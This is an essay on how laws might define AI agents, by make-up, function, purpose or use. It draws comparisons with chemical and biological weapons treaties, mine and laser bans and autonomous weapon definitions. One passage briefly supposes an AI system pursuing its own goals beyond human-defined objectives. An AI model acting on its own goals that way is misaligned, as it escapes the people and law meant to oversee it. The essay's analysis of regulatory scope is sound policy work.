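# Defining AI agents in law by what they do or by what they are

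## What a legal definition must do, and what an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions in a digital or physical environment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and manage accounts. A legislature that wants to restrict them must state which systems the restriction covers. Lawyers call that part of a law its material scope.

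Drafters have long had two main ways to write a legal definition. They can identify the regulated thing by what it is made of, as a treaty annex does when it lists chemicals, or by what it does, however it is built. The choice matters in practice because engineers keep changing how they build things, some people redesign products to escape a rule, and an inspector or a court eventually has to decide whether a particular system meets the definition.

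### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer at an online shop types "the checkout page fails for customers in Canada, fix it" into a coding agent and goes to lunch. Five parts are at work:

- The model is a large file of numbers, set during training, together with the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. It takes in text and returns text.
- The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools, permissions and a loop in which to act.
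- The tools are other programs the scaffold can run, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser.
- The permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the tools can reach, and which actions must wait for a person's approval.
- The goal is the programmer's instruction.

The scaffold sends the instruction to the model along with a list of the shop's files. The model returns text that contains a request to open the payment file. The scaffold detects the request, opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The next reply contains a correction, which the scaffold saves and tests. If the test fails, the scaffold sends the error message back to the model and the loop continues. The programmer specified none of these calls, so this is self-initiated tool use, in which a system chooses and calls outside software without a person having specified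 that call.

Without the scaffold and tools, the same model in a plain chat window only prints a suggested correction, and nothing happens to the shop until a person copies it across. If the loop is restored but the agent can reach only a copy of the code on an isolated machine, a bad command ruins only the copy. If the agent holds the password to the live customer database, the same command can delete real orders. If the goal becomes "find a way into this competitor's server", the shop's repair tool becomes a means of attack. The model file is identical in all these cases, so a law that names only the model treats them alike.

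Courts and regulators have already had to decide where a model ends and the system around it begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They searched laws, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. They also describe a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had elicited the output.

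A company can also use the boundary as a defence. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, argued that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of face data. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

### The kinds of definition

| Kind | What decides whether the law applies | A short example | The same approach to a coding agent |
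|---|---|---|---|
| Product-based | The thing's make-up, name or technical specification | A listed chemical | Any system that contains a named model |
| Function-based | What the thing does or can do, however it is built | A weapon that selects its own targets | Any system that runs commands without a person approving each one |
| Purpose-based | What the holder intends the thing for | A chemical that someone keeps in order to poison people | An agent that its owner keeps for breaking into computers |
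| Use-based | The setting in which the system works | Software that ranks job applicants | An agent that maintains a hospital's dosing software |

A performance threshold is a number, such as range, speed or training compute, above which a rule applies. It can be part of a function-based definition or a product-based one. A missile's range measures what the missile can do. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, describes how the model was made. AI laws that define a model by its training compute use it as a proxy for what the model can do.

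Purpose and use require different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. An inspector can often see a use in the workplace, whereas a purpose is in the holder's mind.

### Rules, standards and the two kinds of error

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the rule's purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses things that purpose does require. Many definitions are both. For example, a law on "software that runs commands without approval" would cover a simple script that backs up an office server every night, but miss an AI agent that asks for one click before each batch of five hundred commands.

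A definition that covers too much can stall regulation. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes a task force that New York's City Council set up in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones deserved oversight. O'Shaughnessy also gives an example of how a definition could cover too little. In 2020, British regulators used an algorithm to derive school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. Students and parents complained about its transparency and robustness, and senior civil servants resigned as a result. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, so a definition limited to complex modern AI would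 have missed it.

Drafters can shift the balance between these errors, but doing so makes the rule worse in other ways. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) shows this with the US rule that then retired airline pilots at sixty. Suppose the aim is to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. One draft bars anyone over sixty. A second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. A third uses tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements.

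Diver compares the drafts on three qualities. Transparency means the words have a settled meaning for the people who must follow them. Accessibility means those people can apply the rule without excessive effort. Congruence means the results match the policy's aim. The age limit is perfectly transparent but grounds many fit pilots. The "unreasonable risk" draft appears to match the aim, but two examiners may read it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are hard to use. Exceptions to the age limit don't help much, because someone must then define which sixty-year-olds are fit enough, which raises the same drafting choice again.

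The pilot rule is easy to adapt to AI agents. "No agent may run more than ten commands without approval" is clear but arbitrary. "No agent may act with unreasonable autonomy" is closer to what a legislature probably wants, but a software company could not confidently plan around it. A table of tools, permissions and settings might work better than either rule for a year or so.

Legal writers call the first kind of command a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when they get their content. A rule has its content before people act, while a court or agency fills in a standard afterwards. Rules generally take more work to write, but standards generally take more work to follow and apply, since individuals must guess at their meaning and adjudicators must work it out case by case. When people can easily find out what a rule requires,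 their conduct is more likely to reflect it. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question, so a rule can be simple or elaborate.

Many firms make small design decisions about agents every week, which favours a rule they can look up. But the work of writing a rule is spread over many decisions only if the rule lasts, and a rule about scaffolds may need rewriting whenever engineers change how scaffolds work.

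### Whether the law should name the technology

Governments often declare that regulation of information and communications technology should be technology-neutral. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated this as a policy one-liner that needed testing and examined what it might mean. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, also found people using the phrase in different senses, and asked whether neutral drafting achieves what legislators want from it. People want neutrality for different reasons, and a law can satisfy one without satisfying another. Some want fairness, so that the law does not favour one product over a rival that does the same job, while others want the law to be abstract enough to outlast current equipment.

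The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses questions whether technology is a good regulatory target, because the harms that justify a law are seldom limited to one technology. Unauthorised access to a hospital's records, for example, is a concern whether the intruder is a person, a simple script or an AI agent, but a statute about agents would not cover the person or the script.

Paul Ohm, a US law professor, has defended the opposite approach in surveillance law, which is to name the technology a statute covers. A technology-neutral statute automatically extends to tools that no legislator considered, and may grant powers or impose burdens that nobody weighed. A statute that names its technology becomes visibly outdated when a new tool appears, so the legislature has to examine the tool and decide how to treat it.

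The short history of AI definitions offers some support to both sides. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy notes that this wording arguably leaves out systems that generate text or images. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, report that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted efforts to amend such definitions, and the OECD revised its own in 2024. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019, instead covers "automated decision systems" based on the impact of their decisions, whatever technology they use, and its definition needed no update. This is evidence that technology-neutral definitions last longer, although Ohm could fairly reply that having to rewrite the other definitions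 made drafters think about generative systems.

Neutral drafting can make compliance harder. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), companies have no difficulty with a rule that requires a particular component, but a rule that requires a particular result can leave them, especially small firms, guessing which technology will satisfy it. Some regulations address this by stating the result and adding examples of technologies that achieve it.

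### Schuett's requirements

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists requirements for legal definitions, drawn from EU and US law, and does not present the list as complete. A definition must not be over-inclusive, which Schuett traces to the principle that government action should be proportionate. It must not be under-inclusive either, because the law would then fail to achieve its aim. It must be precise and understandable, since people are entitled to know their obligations. It should also be practicable, meaning that someone can apply it easily, using information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

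The term "artificial intelligence" does badly on this checklist. Definitions based on achieving goals include game-playing programs that need no regulation, and exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. Schuett therefore advises legislators to drop the term from scope provisions and name the sources of the risk they care about. These are techniques ("how it is made"), applications ("what it is used for") and capabilities ("what it can do"), which correspond roughly to product-based, use-based and function-based definitions.

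Schuett grades all three as precise, understandable and practicable, but under-inclusive when used alone, and acknowledges that the grading is subjective. Only applications avoid over-inclusion. A definition based on the capability to move physical objects, for instance, would cover both industrial robots and vending machines, which pose very different risks. Capabilities are the most flexible basis for a definition, because today's techniques may fall out of use within a few years and new applications will almost certainly appear.

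Two of the grades for capabilities seem too high for coding agents. Schuett calls capabilities precise because a system either can or cannot manipulate its physical surroundings. This reasoning works for a robot arm, but whether a coding agent can break into a server depends on its tools, its instructions and how many attempts it gets, so the answer is a matter of degree and can change quickly even if the model stays the same. The OECD's revision also counts against the high grade for flexibility, because a capability definition that consists of a closed list of outputs quickly becomes outdated.

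Schuett proposes to solve this by combining elements in the definition. A law might, for example, cover only facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added condition excludes harmless cases but also creates a loophole. A supplier that trained its system by another method would fall outside this law while selling the police the same service.

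### What lawmakers have written

Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the *Wayne Law Review*, shows how governments have drafted definitions of AI. Weitzel gathered one hundred texts from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and coded the wording by hand. The sample is not exhaustive and mixes binding laws with national strategies and international declarations.

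| Element in the text | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| A particular substrate, such as a machine | 48 |
| The word "system" | 48 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Resemblance to humans | 36 |
| Objectives or goals | 33 |
| No definition at all | 32 |
| Inference or reasoning | 31 |
| A specific architecture | 17 |

Most definitions describe what a system does. Autonomy or decision-making is the most common element, and only 17 texts mention how the system works inside. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions so loose that, on Weitzel's reading, a sundial would qualify as AI, because it is an engineered object that converts an input (the angle of the sun) into a new statement about the world (the hour).

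Autonomy is not a much better criterion. The usual phrase, "varying levels of autonomy", sets no minimum. Weitzel points out that a user who asks a computer to show a photograph of a dog gives it a little autonomy, because the machine sets some two million pixels. But a developer could get around a strict minimum by having the system present its recommendations so confidently that most users approve them without thinking, and then maintaining that a human decided. Weitzel suggests requiring "substantial" autonomy or, better, naming the decision at stake, such as autonomy over dismissing an employee. Bills that define AI by autonomous action and tool use face the same difficulty.

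None of the surveyed texts defines "system", and for agents this may be the more serious gap. Weitzel imagines a hiring application that consults a weather application to estimate how many outdoor workers are needed. If a system includes everything the hiring application needs to work, the rules for hiring software also cover the weather application, even if its maker has never heard of the other firm. A coding agent raises this problem at every step because it calls programs that other people wrote and writes new ones as it works.

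A third weakness concerns goals. The OECD's 2019 wording, which several governments copied, refers to systems that act "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Weitzel argues that a system pursuing its own goals would fall outside the law just when it became most dangerous, and that the 2024 replacement, "explicit or implicit objectives", has the same flaw. A court might well disagree, because the 2019 text covers systems that *can* produce outputs for human-defined objectives, and a system that pursues its own goals usually still can. The US standards institute NIST avoids the argument by referring only to "a given set of objectives".

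### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare definitions from weapons treaties, export lists and AI statutes.

Schuett's requirement of flexibility is that a definition should still work when technology changes. Engineers with no interest in the law will find new ways to build what it covers, and ordinary progress can push harmless products past a fixed numerical threshold.

A legal definition should also be hard to evade by redesigning a product. Schuett and Diver mostly judge a definition against the cases that exist when someone applies it, but people who dislike a rule change their products to avoid it. The maker of a coding agent can sell the model and the scaffold through separate companies, or add an approval button that users click without reading what they are approving.

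Someone must be able to prove that a given system meets the definition. This requirement is harder to meet than Schuett's practicability requirement, because the party with the information may be hiding it. An inspector can compare a model file with a registered copy, but permissions are harder to check because an operator can change them just before an inspection and change them back afterwards.

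Finally, people need to be able to tell in advance what the law covers. A developer should know, before giving a chatbot access to a command line, whether that access would make the chatbot a regulated agent.

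## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban defined by purpose, with lists beneath it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, combines a purpose-based definition with a product-based one. It bans chemicals according to what the holder intends them for, but its routine inspections rely mainly on lists of named chemicals. A substance can therefore be an illegal weapon without appearing on any list. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test but no lists or inspectors, so comparing the two treaties gives some idea of what the lists add.

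### Article II, step by step

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, carries out the CWC and publishes its text. Article II defines a chemical weapon in three steps.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. This definition is based on what a chemical can do, and it is very wide, covering chlorine, many pesticides and most anaesthetics. Article II also covers precursors, the ingredients that react at any stage in making a toxic chemical.

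The second step is purpose. Every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for one of four permitted purposes:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research or medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

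Third, the "types and quantities" of the chemicals must be consistent with the permitted purpose. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but that purpose would not justify ten tonnes.

Lawyers call the second and third steps together the general purpose criterion. Separate clauses cover munitions and devices "specifically designed" to harm people with toxic chemicals, and the equipment for using them. Each part counts as a chemical weapon on its own, whether it is an empty gas shell or a drum of nerve agent without a shell.

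The check on types and quantities makes purpose easier to prove, because an inspector can weigh what is stored. A law on AI agents could similarly compare an agent's tools and permissions with its owner's stated purpose. The online shop's coding agent needs access to the shop's server, but its owner would struggle to explain a stock of passwords for other companies' servers. The number of copies of an agent someone holds would be poor evidence of purpose, because copying software costs almost nothing.

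### The three schedules

An annex to the CWC lists chemicals in three schedules. Governments must declare who makes or uses these chemicals, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. The schedules open with a warning that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (reprinted in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

| Schedule | What belongs there | Examples | Main duties |
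|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons, or close relatives of them, and little peaceful use | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | States may make small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, at declared facilities |
| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Plants declare what they make, process or consume above a threshold |
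| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | Sites declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

Thiodiglycol illustrates how the purpose-based ban and the lists work together. Manufacturers use it in inks and textile dyes, but it is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) places thiodiglycol in Schedule 2 and sulfur mustard in Schedule 1.

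Suppose a dye works uses twelve tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Under Article II, the stock would be a chemical weapon if the owner had no permitted purpose for it, but dyeing cloth is a permitted industrial purpose and twelve tonnes is a believable amount for a large works. Because thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, the firm must also report it, and inspectors may visit. According to UK government guidance for firms (2016), the aim of such a visit is to check that the declaration is accurate and that the site's activities match it.

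Now suppose the owner secretly sets aside two tonnes for a militia that wants to make mustard gas. The chemical and its schedule are unchanged, but those two tonnes have become a chemical weapon because their purpose has changed. An inspector will discover this only by finding a shortfall in the stock or the accounts.

Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, and water companies buy it by the tonne. As Chemistry World points out, its use as a weapon in Syria still broke the treaty because Article II covers it like any other toxic chemical.

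The OPCW inspects sites routinely. In 2018 it carried out 299 inspections at 276 sites in 45 countries, not counting its continuous work in Syria (OPCW 2019). According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, verification also covers plants that make organic chemicals not listed in the schedules, since such a plant might be able to switch products.

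### Novichok

Novichok is the common name for a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers considered these agents in 2011, but the published chemical structures contradicted one another and nobody could verify any of them. The schedules did not change between 1997 and 2020.

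On 4 March 2018 someone used one of these agents in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. An OPCW team took its own samples at Britain's request, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed Dawn Sturgess, a British woman.

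The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) acknowledges that the Novichok agent used in the attack was on no schedule. The attack broke the treaty anyway. The CWC's ban had covered Novichok agents since the treaty took effect, because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose. Member states still wanted the agents listed so that inspectors could monitor them.

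| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposals, in five parts |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the joint proposal; Russia dissociates itself but does not block it |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes down the Russian package |
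| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sends both proposals to the full conference of member states |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the joint proposal and a modified Russian one by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect for all member states |

Listing took twenty-seven months from the Salisbury attack and almost twenty from the first proposal. The last six months were a fixed delay, because changes to the annex bind every member 180 days after formal notice. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) sets out this procedure, which doesn't require any parliament to ratify the changes. An ordinary treaty amendment would probably have taken longer.

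The rival proposals differed in how broadly they defined the new entries. The joint proposal defined two families by a general formula, much as some drug laws do. Each formula has four positions where a chemist can attach side chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle counts 879 possible chains, not counting those that contain rings. Two of the positions can hold any of these chains or a single hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two are interchangeable and must hold chains, which gives 386,760 different pairs. Multiplying these options gives about 300 billion possible molecules.

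Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia objected that the broad formula might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still not be enough. Academic researchers also worried that both proposals covered too few chemicals. A list drawn this way can include too much and too little at once, even though it defines its chemicals precisely. It is also hard to use because, as Kelle notes, an official without chemical training may be unable to tell whether a given molecule fits one of the formulas. Russia eventually dropped a further group of chemicals that the OPCW's director-general had judged unsuitable for Schedule 1, which cleared the way for the compromise.

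Listing Novichok agents imposed new duties on anyone who held them openly, but left the ban on using them as weapons unchanged. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out these duties. A state already working with the newly listed chemicals at an undeclared site had to declare the site by 2 October 2020 if it planned to continue the following year. A state planning a new site had to give 180 days' notice. Every year states must report what they did with the chemicals and what they plan to do, and they must notify the OPCW of any transfer to another country. Inspectors visit the declared sites. The OPCW also added data on the chemicals to the database that its laboratories use to identify samples.

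The amendment added no precursors to Schedule 1. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* (2022) describes international coverage of the agents and their precursors as uneven.

### After the amendment

In August 2020, less than three months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that combined structural features of two of the new entries but matched neither. The ban itself covered the agent without amendment. It is not publicly known whether the agent's makers designed it to avoid the list or had made it long before. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated.

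Navalny survived, but he died in a Russian prison in 2024. Five European governments later announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American dart frogs. Their *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026) accuses Russia of breaking both the chemical and the biological conventions. Russia says he died of natural causes, and Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia rejected the accusation in a note to the OPCW.

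Epibatidine, a frog toxin, is on none of the schedules. If the five governments are right, the purpose test covered it even though nobody had thought to list it, because Article II disregards a chemical's origin. But the case against Russia rests on laboratory samples and an inference about who had the means, motive and opportunity, and the declaration system contributed nothing to it.

### Whether law enforcement includes knockout gas

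The purpose test has its own weakness. States can disagree about what a permitted purpose includes, and their main recent dispute was over law enforcement. Police can lawfully use tear gas under the CWC, which defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" suggests that some other law enforcement uses are lawful.

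In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling it with chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The operation freed the hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Doctors use such drugs, including the opioid fentanyl, safely under controlled conditions, but releasing them into the air is much more dangerous. The OPCW's scientific advisers explained that an aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond differently to the same dose, and a chemical meant to overpower an armed group must act fast.

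A state that wants to keep the option can argue that rescuing hostages is plainly law enforcement. The reply is that the type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the permitted purpose. Chayes, Meselson and Smith had already applied this reasoning to tear gas in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. They argued that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical, so even tear gas must satisfy the general purpose criterion.

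In December 2021 the conference of member states adopted the stricter reading by 85 votes to 10, with Russia and China against. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that releasing such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. It does not affect other permitted uses, such as surgery. Because the decision relies on current science, the conference also asked the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject.

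Alexander Shulgin, Russia's representative at the OPCW, complained to the Russian state news agency TASS that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, out of some 10,000 candidates used in farming, medicine and other fields. The complaint is partly fair, because a police force must know how a chemical acts on the body before it can tell whether the decision applies. But a list of names would have had the same problem as the Novichok list. The decision instead defines the chemicals by their function (acting on the central nervous system) and method of delivery, so it covers drugs that chemists have not yet invented.

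Shulgin's other objection, also in TASS, was that the OPCW can decide only by consensus, so the vote had no legal or practical meaning. But the treaty allows a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance when consensus fails. It is less clear whether a majority's reading of a treaty binds a state that voted against it. As long as Russia rejects the majority's reading, it and most other states will interpret the ban differently.

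### The Biological Weapons Convention without lists

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. This wording differs slightly from the CWC's, which refers to what the holder intends. Justification is in principle easier than intent to judge from outside.

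In practice nobody had the job of judging it. The treaty created no inspectorate and required no declarations. A state that suspected another could consult that state or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly developed biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions the following year but could not prove them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin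 acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The purpose test failed because outsiders could not see the tonnes of anthrax that the Soviet Union had prepared for warheads, and because the Soviet Union had never had to make a declaration that they could check. The definition itself was not at fault, since nobody seriously argued that the anthrax had a peaceful justification.

Schedules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention might not have exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can lawfully keep a small sample for vaccine research, then grow a dangerous amount from it within days using much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. An inspector can therefore infer less from the quantity found there than from the quantity in a chemical store. The United States made a related argument in 2001, when it rejected a draft agreement to add inspections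 to the Biological Weapons Convention. It said the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put companies' secrets at risk. Negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

### Do the lists make the ban enforceable?

Supporters of the CWC's design can say that the purpose test keeps the ban current while the lists make it enforceable. The first point is well supported. Chlorine, the Salisbury agent, the 2020 variant and epibatidine were all unlisted when attackers are said to have used them, and the ban covered each one without amendment. The exception is the law enforcement dispute, where member states had to vote on what that purpose meant.

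The second half is true mainly of people who intend to comply. A dye works can use the schedules to see which chemicals to report, and inspectors can then check the reported figures against the stock. A state with a secret programme leaves it out of its declaration. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven people and two research institutes over what the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* calls an undeclared Russian programme involving Novichok and epibatidine. Novichok agents had been in Schedule 1 for six years by then.

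Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member's territory, whether or not a listed chemical is involved. After the 2020 poisoning, 45 states formally questioned Russia and received many documents that did not answer their questions. In 2022, Kelle thought these states had decided not to go further for the time being, and doubted that a challenge inspection would prove who was responsible. It would certainly have deepened the political split in the OPCW.

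Syria is the clearest case of a false declaration. It joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which international teams removed and destroyed, but it did not declare all its weapons. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in August 2026, more than a year and a half after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs. Inspectors could check the bombs against Syria's declaration, but the government cooperated only after Assad fell. The work also needs money, and *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

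## Mines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: definitions by function

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 has a function-based definition of the anti-personnel mines it bans, because the definition depends on how a mine goes off. It covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure or kill someone. Lawyers call this kind of trigger victim activation. The convention doesn't list any models, and the owner's intentions make no difference.

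### The Claymore and the tripwire

The Claymore is a curved plastic case containing explosive and about 700 steel balls. A soldier can set one beside a path, run a wire back to a hiding place and squeeze a switch when enemy troops appear. The convention allows this because a person decides when to fire. It bans the same Claymore as a mine if the soldier stretches a tripwire across the path instead, because whoever walks into the wire sets off the explosion.

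The distinction fits the treaty's aim, since a soldier can hold fire when a child comes down the path. It is harder to apply in a depot, where no one can tell from a crate of Claymores how troops will fire them. To address this, a few member states have modified their Claymores so that only a firing command can set them off.

The definition still works when mines are built in new ways. Armed groups make them from cooking pots and fertiliser, and the ban covers these too if a footstep triggers them. The word "designed" has caused more problems. A 1996 protocol on mines had used "primarily designed", which let a manufacturer argue that a mine's main purpose was something else, and the Ottawa drafters dropped "primarily". Governments still disagree about anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or tilt rods, which a person on foot can set off. Many member states, along with the International Committee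 of the Red Cross, say such a mine is banned because of what it does. Some other members say it is lawful because its makers designed it for vehicles.

Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the convention. They cited the threat from Russia and did not object to its wording.

### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons relies even more heavily on design. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, even if this is just one of their combat functions. Accidentally blinding someone with a rangefinder or a laser aimed at a tank's sights does not break the rule. The protocol also defines blindness numerically, as eyesight worse than 20/200 in both eyes with no prospect of recovery.

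This wording let armies keep the laser equipment they already had, which probably made agreement easier. The drawback is that two lasers of equal power can have different legal status. A "dazzler" that temporarily overwhelms a driver's vision at 200 metres may destroy the retina at 10 metres. Because the beam alone can't show that a laser is illegal, an accuser needs design papers, test records or sales brochures.

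The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 takes a product-based approach. It covers munitions that release explosive submunitions, or bomblets, weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
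- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector can check most of the exemption's conditions by opening a shell and counting and weighing its submunitions. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies. It releases two submunitions that descend slowly while their sensors search for an armoured vehicle to fire at. Numerical limits also encourage designers to build weapons that fall just inside them, as missile range limits do. A shell with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms is lawful, but adding a tenth would make it unlawful.

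The requirement to detect a target complicates later negotiations. In 2008, drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard, because such weapons would scatter fewer explosives among civilians, but campaigners against autonomous weapons object to much the same function.

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition of an autonomous weapon began in an internal US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 of 2012. The 2023 revision, quoted in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...".

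"Once activated" allows for a person to switch the weapon on, and "further" means that this earlier decision does not count as the intervention that would take the weapon outside the definition. "Can" makes capability the test. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by intended use instead, as one "intended to only engage" targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose targets, but that its owner means to use only against targets an operator has selected, seems to fit both definitions. The overlap has been tolerable partly because the directive bans neither kind of weapon. It requires senior officials to approve the development and fielding of many autonomous weapons.

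In 2014 the Red Cross introduced the idea of critical functions, the automated functions of a weapon that raise legal and ethical concerns. It first listed these as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Modern weapons also automate navigation, flight control, communications and fault-finding, but few people object to that. In 2015 the Red Cross shortened the list to selecting and attacking, with "select" covering searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Its 2026 wording refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention.

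A United Nations expert group in Geneva produced the most recent definition, that of autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft known as the rolling text. ASIL Insights (2025) reported that international law still had no consensus definition of autonomous weapons. The group adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its final report.

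| Words in paragraph 25 | Effect | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | The camera, the computer and the gun can be in different places | Which shared sensors and programs belong to the weapon |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | A system counts even if nobody uses the capability | How close to ready the capability must be |
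| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Weapons that cannot kill fall outside | How to treat a weapon built to hit objects that may have people inside |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | A person's involvement can take the system outside | How much involvement is enough |

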